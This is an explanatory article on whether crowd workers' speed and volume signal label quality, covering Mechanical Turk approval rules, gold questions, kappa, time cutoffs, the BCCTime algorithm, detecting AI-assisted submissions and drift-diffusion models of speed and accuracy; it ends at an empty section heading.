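# Worker speed and volume as signals of quality in crowdsourced labels

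## Crowdsourced labels and how their quality is judged

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people over the internet to label data. A worker might mark whether a photo is fit to publish, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and test machine-learning systems. The buyer seldom meets the workers and doesn't know most of the right answers in advance, so it is hard to tell a good worker from a bad one.

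Buyers can easily find out how long a worker takes on each item and how many items the worker has done, and they often treat both as hints about quality. *Time per item* is the number of seconds a worker spends on one item. *Throughput* is the number of items a worker completes per hour or day, and *volume* is the total completed in a project or on a platform. A slow worker can have a higher volume than a fast one. Someone who spends 10 seconds on each photo and quits after an hour has a volume of 360, while someone who spends a minute on each photo and works for 20 hours has a volume of 1,200.

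### From a photo to a majority label

Most early studies of crowd labels took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon launched in 2005. Buyers, or "requesters", posted small jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs). A HIT typically paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The site closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but the company did not say how many were still active at the end. Firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work. The Next Web also cites a 2023 Swiss study which found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Very quick answers in a late dataset from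 the site may therefore be the work of AI.

Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, a page of instructions for programmers, describes a requester who wants to screen photos for inappropriate content. The requester puts 20 photos into one HIT, sets a price and asks for three workers. If two workers mark a photo "acceptable" and one marks it "inappropriate", the requester's software stores "acceptable" as the photo's label. The combined label is the *consensus*, reached here by majority vote.

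Voting helps because independent mistakes tend to fall on different photos. If each worker answers a two-way question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three workers is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94%. These figures are optimistic because real workers tend to make mistakes on the same confusing photos.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made the early case for crowdsourced labeling in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82, ten for every item in five language tasks. In one task, workers read 800 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. The majority vote of ten workers was 89.7% accurate, while experts labeling parts of the same material had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. In another task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines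 on a scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings instead of taking a majority vote. On average, it took four workers to do as well as one expert.

The "fast" in that title refers to the whole batch, not to any one worker. Ten people produced 300 ratings of word similarity in under 11 minutes. Each person rated 30 pairs and could have spent up to 22 seconds on each pair.

A simple majority vote counts careless and careful workers equally, so Snow and colleagues also tried weighting votes by each worker's reliability, which they estimated from a small set of items with expert labels. In the simplest version of this method, a worker with accuracy *a* gets a vote of weight log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). The weight is zero for someone who guesses at random between two answers, about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and about 2.2 at 90%, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers. Their fuller version, which tracked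 each worker's errors separately for each possible answer, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence pairs and 3.4% on a task about the order of events. Because expert labels cost money, buyers are tempted to use speed and volume instead, which seem to offer a free estimate of each worker's quality.

### Pay, approval and gold questions

Mechanical Turk paid a fixed price per piece, so faster workers earned more per hour. In one experiment from *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers rated the sentiment of ten short texts for 80 cents. The researchers expected this to take four minutes, or $12 an hour. Three workers reported hourly earnings of $22.15, $48.00 and $50.53 on a review site. At $48 an hour, the task takes one minute, or six seconds per text. The requester can't tell from those earnings whether a worker spent the six seconds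 reading or just clicking.

Approval was the main check on haste. After a worker submitted a HIT, the requester had 30 days to approve and pay for it or reject it. Amazon took no part in the decision. Each decision counted toward the worker's *approval rate*, which Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines as the percentage of a worker's submitted assignments that requesters approved. The site kept the rate at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, because a single rejection can change the rate sharply when there are few assignments. A new worker with thirty rejections could therefore still have a 100% rate, so requesters who relied on the rate also had to require a minimum number of approved HITs.

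Requesters set very different qualification requirements. Workshop notes from CommunityData.Science, a research group, recommended a 95% approval rate and 1,000 approved assignments. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* surveyed forum posts, tutorials and Amazon's own blog and found that 5,000 or more approved HITs was a common requirement. Amazon also gave a "Masters" award to workers with a strong record over thousands of HITs. Requesters could also write a qualification test with an answer key and admit only people who scored well. The term "qualified workers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requirement was used. A test can consist of the same kind of item as the task, which a worker with 5,000 approvals may never have seen.

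A worker's approval rate also depends partly on which requesters they have worked for. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems she dealt with as an organiser for Turkopticon, a workers' group. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, wrote in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026), an essay for In These Times, that requesters could refuse payment with no repercussions. Both are advocates for the workers, but Amazon's own rules did let requesters decide whether to approve work.

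Requesters can use gold questions to check workers' answers directly. A *gold label* comes from a trusted source, such as an expert, and the requester mixes a few items that have gold labels in with the rest. In Amazon's photo example, 5 of the 20 photos have known answers. A worker must get at least 4 of them right to earn approval; otherwise, the software leaves the worker's other 15 answers out of the agreement count. With only five gold questions, workers can pass without judging the photos. On questions with two possible answers, someone who flips a coin gets at least 4 of 5 right about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). Someone who marks every photo "acceptable" passes whenever at least 4 of the 5 are acceptable.

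### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

*Accuracy* is the share of a worker's labels that match gold labels. If a worker labels 20 photos and 17 of the labels match an expert's, the worker's accuracy is 85%.

*Agreement with consensus* is the share of a worker's labels that match the consensus of the other workers, so measuring it requires no expert. Suppose a worker labels 17 of 20 photos correctly, and the majority of the others is wrong on only two photos, both of which this worker got right. The worker then matches the consensus on 15 photos, which gives an agreement of 75% even though the worker's accuracy is 85%. Agreement is a good proxy for accuracy only to the extent that the consensus is reliable.

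The definition leaves out the worker's own vote, and with few voters this matters a great deal. An older automatic scoring system, which Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* documents, kept the worker's vote in. In its example, three workers answer four questions about a garment:

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
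| C | large | large | large | large |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none |

Question D has no majority, so the system ignored it. Worker 1 sided with the majority on the other three questions and scored 100%, while Workers 2 and 3 scored 66% each. But Worker 1's own vote created the majority on two of those questions. Without it, question A is tied between "coat" and "sweater", and question B between "blue" and "green". Only on question C did Worker 1 match a majority of the other workers. Requesters could also set this system to reject work automatically when the agreement score fell below a threshold. Where they did, a worker's approval rate partly measured agreement with the consensus.

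Leaving out the judge's own vote works for ratings as well as for yes-or-no labels. In the headline task, Snow and colleagues compared each of six experts with the average of the other five. The typical correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. For single crowd workers, compared with the experts in the same way, it was 0.43.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that people agree by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this:

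kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into "normal" and "abnormal". They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Other definitions of chance agreement give 0.68 and 0.70 in this example. With more than two raters, researchers most often average over all the pairs.

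Kappa helps catch workers who rush by giving every item the same label. If the consensus is "acceptable" for 90% of photos and a worker clicks "acceptable" on every photo without looking, the worker agrees with the consensus 90% of the time. But chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

### From comparisons to a reward model

When labels are used to train an AI assistant, the item is usually a prompt with two candidate answers, and the label is a worker's choice between them. A collection of such choices is a *human-feedback dataset*. Developers use it to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores an answer to a given prompt. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts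 the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, using many prompts that no worker saw. Workers' labelling habits can therefore affect the assistant's answers. If hurried workers tended to pick the longer answer without reading either one, the reward model would give longer answers higher scores, and the assistant would start to write longer answers.

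### Careless or practised

People usually assume that fast work is careless, since workers paid by the task can earn more in the same time by skipping the reading. Some requesters therefore set a minimum working time. If the assumption is right, slower workers should agree more with the consensus.

Fast workers may instead be the practised ones. Somebody who has screened thousands of photos knows the interface and has met most of the awkward cases. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* reports that experienced workers have strategies for finding and completing tasks rapidly. If speed reflects practice, fast workers should agree more with the consensus, and they would often be the prolific ones too. Snow and colleagues found that a relatively small number of workers usually do a large portion of a job, but they worried about "high-volume but low-quality workers".

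The *time–agreement relation* is positive when slower workers agree more with the consensus, and negative when faster workers do. It should be positive if fast workers are careless and negative if they are fast because they are practiced. A crowd can easily contain both kinds of fast worker, in which case the sign depends on the mix, and a relation near zero could mean that the two effects roughly cancel out rather than that speed is irrelevant. Because the relation covers only time per item, volume needs a separate comparison, since a worker can label many items either by working quickly or by working long hours.

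## How working time is recorded and used to filter workers

### What the clock records

A crowdsourcing platform usually records when a worker accepts a task and when they submit it. Requesters see the difference as the working time, which includes any breaks the worker took. If a task contains 20 photos, the requester gets only the total time and divides it by 20. A worker who studied the first photo for a minute and clicked through the other 19 therefore looks the same as one who spent the same total time working at a steady pace.

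For datasets that record only submission times, an analyst can treat the gap between one submission and the next as the time per item. This works tolerably for someone who does one item after another, but it counts any break as time spent on the next item and gives no time for the first item of a session.

A requester can measure working time more accurately by building timers into the task page. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues timed each page of an online survey and added up the times. They left out the consent page because some sessions had opened well before the survey began.

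Queues inflate acceptance-to-submission times. Mechanical Turk let workers accept several tasks at once and work on them later, but the recorded time for each task started at acceptance. If someone accepts ten tasks together and spends 30 seconds on each, the recorded times are 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300 seconds. The average is 165 seconds, more than five times the actual working time per task.

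Open tabs can also inflate recorded working time, since a worker may have several tasks running at once or leave one open while away. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used start and completion times from Prolific. They discarded every task that ran for more than two hours, to reduce the influence of abandoned sessions, and counted how many other Prolific tasks the worker had open at the same time. A two-hour cap removes extreme values, but it doesn't correct the time recorded for a two-minute task that sat open for 40 minutes.

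Workers may also inflate their recorded times on purpose, finishing a task and then waiting to submit it, because a requester might reject quick work. In *Precision Telemedicine through Crowdsourced Machine Learning*, Washington, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) asked workers to watch short YouTube videos of children, some of them autistic, and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about each child's behaviour. The videos on Mechanical Turk lasted 44 seconds on average, yet some recorded times exceeded several hours. The researchers attributed this to workers inflating their times for fear of seeming too quick, and excluded all the Mechanical Turk times from their analysis.

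The researchers may well have been right about the motive. On Mechanical Turk, they let workers go on to more videos only after passing checks that included time spent, which gave workers a good reason to dawdle. But a worwho queued tasks or forgot an open tab would produce the same times, so it's impossible to tell from the times alone which explanation is right. On Microworkers, the other platform in the study, the researchers accepted only responses that took at least two minutes per video. They did analyse those times, although a worker who knows about such a minimum can wait it out.

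### Medians, logarithms and a worker's own pace

Recorded times are skewed even for honest workers, because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. A single long break can greatly raise a worker's mean time. If a worker labels ten items in 10 seconds each but takes a half-hour break with the last one open, that item's recorded time is 1,810 seconds. The mean time per item is then 190 seconds, but the median, the middle value once the times are in order, is still 10 seconds.

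Real data show a similar but smaller gap between the average and the median. In *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk*, Tosti-Kharas and Conley (2016) paid workers to read and classify people's short accounts of events in their careers. In one batch, workers took 70 seconds per story on average, but the median was 48 seconds.

A median is robust to errors only when they affect fewer than half of the values. In the queue example above, the median is 165 seconds, the same as the mean.

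Analysts often take the logarithm of each time. On a log scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so going from 5 to 10 seconds counts as much as going from 50 to 100. Long times still affect the average, but much less. In the lunch-break example, averaging the logs of the ten times and converting back gives about 17 seconds. Logs also suit the way people think about speed, because a worker who is "twice as fast" as another is ahead by the same distance on the log scale for both easy and hard items.

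Another common step is to divide each time by the worker's own median. If Ana's median is 8 seconds and Ben's is 24, then an item that took Ana 16 seconds and Ben 48 took each of them twice as long as usual. This normalisation removes lasting differences between people, such as reading speed or a slow internet connection, so it can show which items slowed a worker down. Because it sets every worker's median to 1, it cannot show which workers are fast. To compare workers, an analyst should instead divide each time by the item's median across workers, so that people don't look slow just because they were given long or difficult items.

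### Measuring effort with time limits

All of these corrections start from the raw duration. To build an error-time curve, the researcher instead sets how long workers have, varies it, and observes how often they get the answer wrong.

The procedure needs items with gold labels and a range of time limits, say seven between a fraction of a second and 20 seconds. Each worker labels items under every limit, in random order, and the page stops accepting input when the timer runs out. Almost everyone fails when the limit is very short, but most people succeed when it is generous. The researcher plots the error rate against the limit and fits an S-shaped curve that falls from left to right.

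Two numbers summarise the curve. One is the time at which the error rate drops to 10%. The other is the area under the curve. If E(t) is the error rate at limit *t*, rescaled so that it runs from 1 down to 0, then

error-time area = ∫ E(t) dt, taken from t = 0 upwards.

The result is in seconds. If every attempt needs some minimum time to succeed, E(t) is the share of attempts that need longer than *t*, and the area is the average time needed.

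The method's developers tested it on common crowd tasks and found that raw duration was misleading. Workers with no time limit took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence, but 5.5 seconds was enough to bring the error rate down to 10%. Raw duration could also rank tasks in the wrong order. Without a time limit, workers took slightly longer to type a tag for a picture (6.9 seconds) than to pick one from a list of 16 (6.4 seconds), but under time limits, typing reached a 10% error rate sooner (4.2 seconds, compared with 5.0).

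The method has some weaknesses. A task that stays difficult however long people have can get a small area, because the rescaling reflects only how much the error rate changes. Where no gold labels exist, researchers have to rely on how well answers given under a time limit agree with each other, or with the same worker's unhurried answer. The curve describes an average worker on a kind of task, so it doesn't directly show whether a particular person was paying attention. It can still provide a defensible minimum time, because if nearly everyone fails at one second, a label that arrived in one second is worth very little.

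### Fixed cutoffs

Most buyers don't measure a curve. They pick a number that seems too short for honest work and throw out everything below it.

In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) counted participants as speeders if they averaged one second or less per question on a long personality questionnaire. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, where they needed a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed HITs, and from Prime Panels, a service that combines several market-research panels. Everyone began with a short screening test of basic English vocabulary. Four attention checks came later, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer.

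| Group | People | One second per item or less | Average seconds per item among the rest | Passed all four attention checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, passed screening | 446 | 14 (3%) | 3.46 | 90% |
| Prime Panels, passed screening | 534 | 10 (2%) | 4.71 | 78% |
| Prime Panels, failed screening | 248 | 24 (10%) | 5.25 | 45% |

The time cutoff finds more speeders in the worst group, but it misses most of the careless people there. About 136 of the 248 people in that group failed at least one attention check, so even if all 24 speeders were among them, the cutoff missed more than 110.

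Raising the cutoff would probably make things worse. With the speeders removed, the Mechanical Turk workers were the fastest of the three groups, but they also did best on the attention checks and gave the most consistent answers about their personalities. A three-second cutoff would likely remove a larger share of them than of the people who had failed a vocabulary test. These were survey answers, not labels, but a cutoff for labels carries the same risk.

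Text adds another difficulty because some items take longer to read than others. Tosti-Kharas and Conley admitted workers in the United States with a 95% approval rate and dropped any response that took 10 seconds or less per story (50 seconds or less for a set of five). They used the same cutoff for every story, though the stories ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the 61-word sample story in their paper takes about 15 seconds to read, so a worker could pass the cutoff without finishing it. A worker could also read a one-sentence story of 20 words in five seconds, answer one question about it honestly, and have the response dropped.

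The number of questions also varied, with some workers giving one rating per story and others rating ten emotions. Ten seconds is enough time to give one rating of a short passage but far too little to give ten. A cutoff that scaled with the word count and the number of questions would fix the worst of this problem with little extra effort.

It is also possible to let the data suggest where the line should go. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers about AI coding agents, had 379 responses from a community channel whose completion times seemed to fall into two clumps. The researchers fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the logarithms of the times. In a model of this kind, if *w* is the overall share of fast responses, and *f* and *g* are the curves for fast and slow ones, the probability that a response with time *t* belongs to the fast clump is

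w·f(t) / (w·f(t) + (1 − w)·g(t)).

The time screen removed 251 of the 379 responses, about two-thirds, and none of the responses the survey had gathered through Prolific. A round-number cutoff chosen in advance would have had little relation to where the two clusters of response times lay. The mixture model only separates quick responses from slow ones. It doesn't show that the quick ones were careless, and it can split a single skewed group in two.

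### BCCTime: a time window for every item

Every cutoff above applies one rule to a whole batch. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016) examined items individually and found that a single rule cannot be right for every item.

The main data came from a task called entity linking. A worker saw a web address and a name from a news article, and judged whether the address was relevant to the name. Mechanical Turk workers judged the same 2,040 pairs in two batches, at one cent per judgment. In India, 25 workers gave 11,205 judgments, and in the United States, 74 workers gave 12,190. Expert editors supplied gold labels. Individual judgments were right 68% of the time in India and 77% in the United States. The records don't show what requirements, if any, the workers had to meet.

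Thirteen of the pairs were correct links with more than ten judgments each. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three of these, with correlations above 0.7, and significantly less accurate on two. The other eight showed no significant relation between speed and accuracy.

"Southern Avenue" is an ambiguous name, so a worker may have to open the linked page and read it to judge the link properly. "Switzerland" came with an address that ended in the word "Switzerland", so a glance was enough. In the Indian batch, the best judgments of the "Switzerland" pair took between 5 and 20 seconds, and workers who spent longer did worse.

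Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 13 tests, on average, so the differences between items are probably real. But the right answer to all 13 was "relevant", so accuracy only measured how often workers chose that answer. If opening the page makes people both slower and readier to say "relevant", the correlation will be positive whether or not the page helped them judge. With so few judgments per pair, the exact sizes of the correlations are unreliable.

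BCCTime is the algorithm that Venanzi and colleagues built in response. It takes in every label and every time, and it has no gold labels to learn from. It works by assuming a story about how the data came about, and then reasoning backwards to the most plausible version of that story:

1. Every item has a true label, which the algorithm doesn't know.
2. Every worker has a *propensity* between 0 and 1, the probability that any given label from that worker is a genuine attempt.
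3. Every item has its own time window, with a lower and an upper edge. Genuine attempts at that item fall inside the window.
4. In a genuine attempt, the answer depends on the worker's *confusion matrix*. This is a table with a row for each possible true label, and the row gives the probability of each answer. A worker might call relevant links "relevant" 80% of the time and irrelevant ones "relevant" 30% of the time.
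5. When the attempt isn't genuine, the answer comes from a general pattern of junk answers that has nothing to do with the true label.
6. The algorithm begins with rough guesses for all the unknowns. For the entity-linking data, it assumed that 70% of labels were genuine and that windows ran from about 10 to 50 seconds. It then adjusts the guesses repeatedly, each in the light of the others, until they settle.

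It estimates the probability of each possible true label for every item, each worker's propensity and confusion matrix, and each item's window.

Suppose an item is relevant and a worker has labelled it "relevant". The worker's propensity to answer genuinely is 0.7, their genuine answers on relevant items are right 80% of the time, and junk answers are "relevant" half the time. If the label's time falls inside the window, the genuine explanation has weight 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the junk explanation has weight 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the label is genuine with probability 0.56 / 0.71, or 79%. If the time falls outside the window, the genuine explanation has no weight, and the label no longer counts as evidence about the item. The worker's propensity also falls, which reduces the weight of their other labels. In practice the window's edges are uncertain, so a label slightly outside keeps some influence.

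BCCTime estimates a minimum and maximum working time for each item and treats all times between them the same. It therefore does not capture upward or downward trends within that range, such as slower work being better for "Southern Avenue" and worse for "Switzerland".

The researchers tested it by comparing its output with the gold labels, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as the score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant link gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

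| Method | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices only | 0.642 | 0.541 |
| One reliability score per worker | 0.720 | 0.626 |
| Confusion matrices and propensity, no times | 0.774 | 0.618 |
| BCCTime | 0.780 | 0.693 |

The paper's headline claim that labels were "up to 11%" more accurate comes from the Indian batch, where an AUC of 0.693 is about 11% higher than the simple reliability score's 0.626. This is a relative difference in AUC and doesn't mean that 11% more of the labels were correct.

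The bottom two rows differ only in whether the algorithm had the working times, so comparing them shows how much the times contributed. The times added 0.075 in the Indian batch, which is a lot, but only 0.006 in the American batch.

Results on a third dataset were similar to those on the American one. For this dataset, 110 workers, with no restrictions on who could join, sorted 300 tweets about the weather into five categories. BCCTime got an average of 73.0% of each category right, compared with 72.7% for a simple majority vote. Each tweet had 20 labels, which may have left little for timing to add. BCCTime estimated a propensity above 0.5 for 97% of the tweet workers, compared with 60% of the Indian workers. This would fit the idea that timing helps most when many workers aren't trying, but three datasets are too few to settle the question.

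Some of the other results are odd. Majority voting scored an AUC of 0.38 in both entity-linking batches, and the share of votes for "relevant" scored 0.21 in the American one, both far worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking that scored 0.21 would give 0.79, which is higher than BCCTime's score. It is hard to see how workers who were right 77% of the time could produce votes that do so much worse than guessing, so the comparison with voting on these two batches deserves little weight.

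The inferred windows in the American batch had upper edges of around 10 seconds, but when the researchers pooled all the items, the most accurate American judgments took between 80 and 1,500 seconds. The slow, accurate judgments may have come from a minority of difficult items, but the paper does not reconcile the two findings.

It also calls BCCTime's estimates of how long items take "up to 100% more informative" than simple averages, where "more informative" means less variable. An algorithm that gave every item the same duration would score even better on that measure.

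BCCTime needs a lot of data because it has many unknowns to estimate. When the researchers gave every method only a small part of the entity-linking labels, the method that uses a single reliability score did better than BCCTime.

### Chatbots and automated agents

Everything so far assumes that the recorded time is time a person spent on the task. But a worker can now paste the question into a chatbot, or give the whole job to an *agent*, a program in which an AI model reads the page and operates the browser.

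Many researchers expect workers who use AI to finish quickly. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as one of the signs. Only an AI-like writing style came up as often.

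In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Participants needed an approval rate above 98%. The survey page logged copying and pasting, and the researchers treated participants as suspect if they repeatedly pasted in text from outside or admitted to using AI. The suspects' median time was 606.5 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, although the researchers had expected the suspects to be faster. Xu and Malkin concluded that screening out fast responses is "not sufficient".

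The difference in times was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). In the standard version of the survey, the researchers suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants and 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI. Nearly all the suspects therefore came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else from Prolific, so the difference could just as well be between platforms, since Mechanical Turk's recorded times can include time a task spent waiting in a queue or an open tab. The safer reading is that AI users were not noticeably faster.

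Sehgal and colleagues had much better evidence because they could see the chats. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and donated their chat histories and Prolific records. They then looked for messages sent while a task was open, and an AI classifier judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It found such help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

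Longer tasks had higher odds of AI help, even after controlling for pay and for how much each worker used ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that short times can identify AI help. It doesn't prove that chatbots slow people down, because the comparison is across thousands of different studies, and long, demanding studies give workers more reason and more time to use AI. Workers who completed more submissions per day did not use it more. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, as most labels do.

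The 1% figure is lower than most earlier estimates, including one of up to 46% for a text-summarising task on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues could not see participants' use of other chatbots, and three-quarters of the participants used at least one other AI service more than once a month. Prolific also has a better reputation for quality than Mechanical Turk had. The rate probably depends heavily on the platform and the task.

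Many researchers take speed as a sign of AI use even though AI users aren't faster, perhaps partly because those researchers were collecting written answers. A worker who pastes in 70 polished words ten seconds after the question appears plainly didn't type them, because the time is too short for that much text. A label is a single click, so its timing can't be checked against the length of the answer, and a worker who copies two long passages into a chatbot, waits, and reads the reply can easily take longer than one who skims the passages.

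When AI agents complete surveys, working time no longer measures human behavior. In early 2026, Rilla and colleagues had nine agents each complete the same survey 40 times. People were expected to finish it in about five minutes, while the agents' median times ranged from 69 to 626 seconds. A rule that rejected responses completed in under two minutes would have caught the typical run of only one agent.

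Much of the variation in the agents' times seems to have come from the models and the computers running them. Three agents ran free models on a desktop computer and took between 305 and 627 seconds. Two others used the same browser software with commercial models running in data centres, and finished in 145 and 163 seconds. The cheapest agents to run were therefore also slow enough to look conscientious. Timing was a poor way to tell the nine agents from people, but the wording of their written answers worked well. Workers who choose the better of two chatbot replies write nothing, so a buyer of those labels can't check wording either, unless the task also asks workers to give a reason in their own words.

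## Why an answer can be fast: haste, skill or an easy item

Even when the recorded time is accurate and the worker didn't use a chatbot, they might label a photo in four seconds because they stopped thinking early, because they are good at the task, or because anyone could judge that photo at a glance. Psychologists have a standard model of choices between two options that separates these explanations.

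### The drift-diffusion model

People tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster, which is called the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces research on this effect in choice tasks to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and compared the accuracy of quick and slow answers.

The explanation most psychologists now favour came from statistics. Abraham Wald studied how to choose between two hypotheses when each piece of evidence takes time and effort to collect. For example, an inspector checking whether a batch of goods has too many defects can test one unit at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In 1960, Stone applied this idea to human choices.

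The *drift-diffusion model* is a continuous version of this process. Imagine a worker deciding whether a photo is acceptable. The worker's evidence is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down from moment to moment. If it reaches +*a*, the worker gives the right answer, and if it reaches −*a*, the wrong one. Two quantities control the result:

- The *drift*, *v*, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the right answer. It is high when the worker is skilled or the item is easy.
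- The *barrier*, *a*, is the amount of evidence the worker wants before answering. It measures caution.

Random noise also moves the evidence, so people sometimes get an item wrong that they would usually get right. The model fixes the standard deviation of this random movement at 1 over one unit of time.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a paper on learning what people like from their choices, gives the two main formulas:

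P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) · tanh(*av*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When the drift is zero, accuracy is 50% and the mean time is *a*².

The accuracy formula comes from the average of exp(−2*v* × evidence), which stays constant as the evidence changes because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. The average starts at 1 because the evidence starts at 0. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the average at the end is *p*·exp(−2*av*) + (1 − *p*)·exp(2*av*). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *p* gives the formula.

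The time formula is easier to derive. The evidence finishes at +*a* with probability *p* and at −*a* otherwise, so its average finishing point is *a*(2*p* − 1). Because the noise averages out to zero, this average also equals the drift multiplied by the mean time. The mean time is therefore *a*(2*p* − 1) / *v*, which equals *a* tanh(*av*) / *v* because 2*p* − 1 = tanh(*av*).

When the item is a pair of chatbot answers, the drift represents how much more the worker likes one answer than the other. The first formula then matches the reward model's, with 2*av* in place of the difference in scores. This is why some researchers hope to infer reward differences from choices and response times together.

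The recorded time also includes *non-decision time*, the time workers spend reading the item and entering the answer. *User Performance Indicators In Task-Based Data Collection Systems* (Chamberlain and O’Reilly, 2014) measured part of this in Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what a highlighted phrase in a text refers to. The median time was 5.0 seconds for answers that needed one click, 9.8 for two and 12.0 for three. Players also took longer when there was more text on the screen. Some items therefore take longer because of the reading and clicking they require, even when they are no harder to judge.

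### Three workers, two of them fast

Both a lower barrier and a higher drift make a worker faster than the baseline in this table:

| Case | Drift *v* | Barrier *a* | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Haste | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Skill, or an easier item | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The hasty worker is 15 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, and the skilled worker is 10 points more accurate. If a unit of time is 10 seconds and everybody needs 5 seconds to read and click, the average recorded times are 12.6 seconds for the baseline worker, 7.3 for the hasty one and 9.8 for the skilled one. The requester sees two workers who are faster than usual, one much less accurate and the other much more accurate.

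The time spent on a single label is even less informative, because times vary widely from one decision to the next. In the baseline case, decision times have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

A worker can also be both skilled and hasty. With a drift of 2 and a barrier of 0.5, accuracy is 0.88 and the mean decision time is 0.19, so this worker matches the baseline's accuracy in a quarter of the decision time. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* concludes that neither speed nor accuracy is a direct measure of ability, because each also depends on how the person chose to trade speed against accuracy.

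Piecework gives people a strong reason to hurry, even if a requester could pay only for right answers. With 5 seconds of reading and clicking per item, the baseline worker would produce about 4.2 right answers a minute. Lowering the barrier to 0.25 would cut accuracy to 62% but raise output to about 6.7 right answers a minute. Heitz reports that people in experiments come close to the barrier that earns them the most, and that they adjust when the best barrier changes. A crowd worker whose mistakes go unnoticed has even less reason to be careful.

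A worker's skill and haste can both change during a project. According to *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025), drift rises steeply as people learn a task and then levels off, while barriers may fall as people grow impatient to finish. A worker who speeds up over 500 photos may therefore be getting more skilled, less careful, or both.

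Haste and skill are also harder to separate in people than in the formulas. Early experiments suggested that telling people to hurry changed only the barrier, but Boag and colleagues cite several later ones in which time pressure also changed the drift. If hurried workers take in less of each item, haste will lower their accuracy more than the table shows.

### Comparing workers, or comparing items

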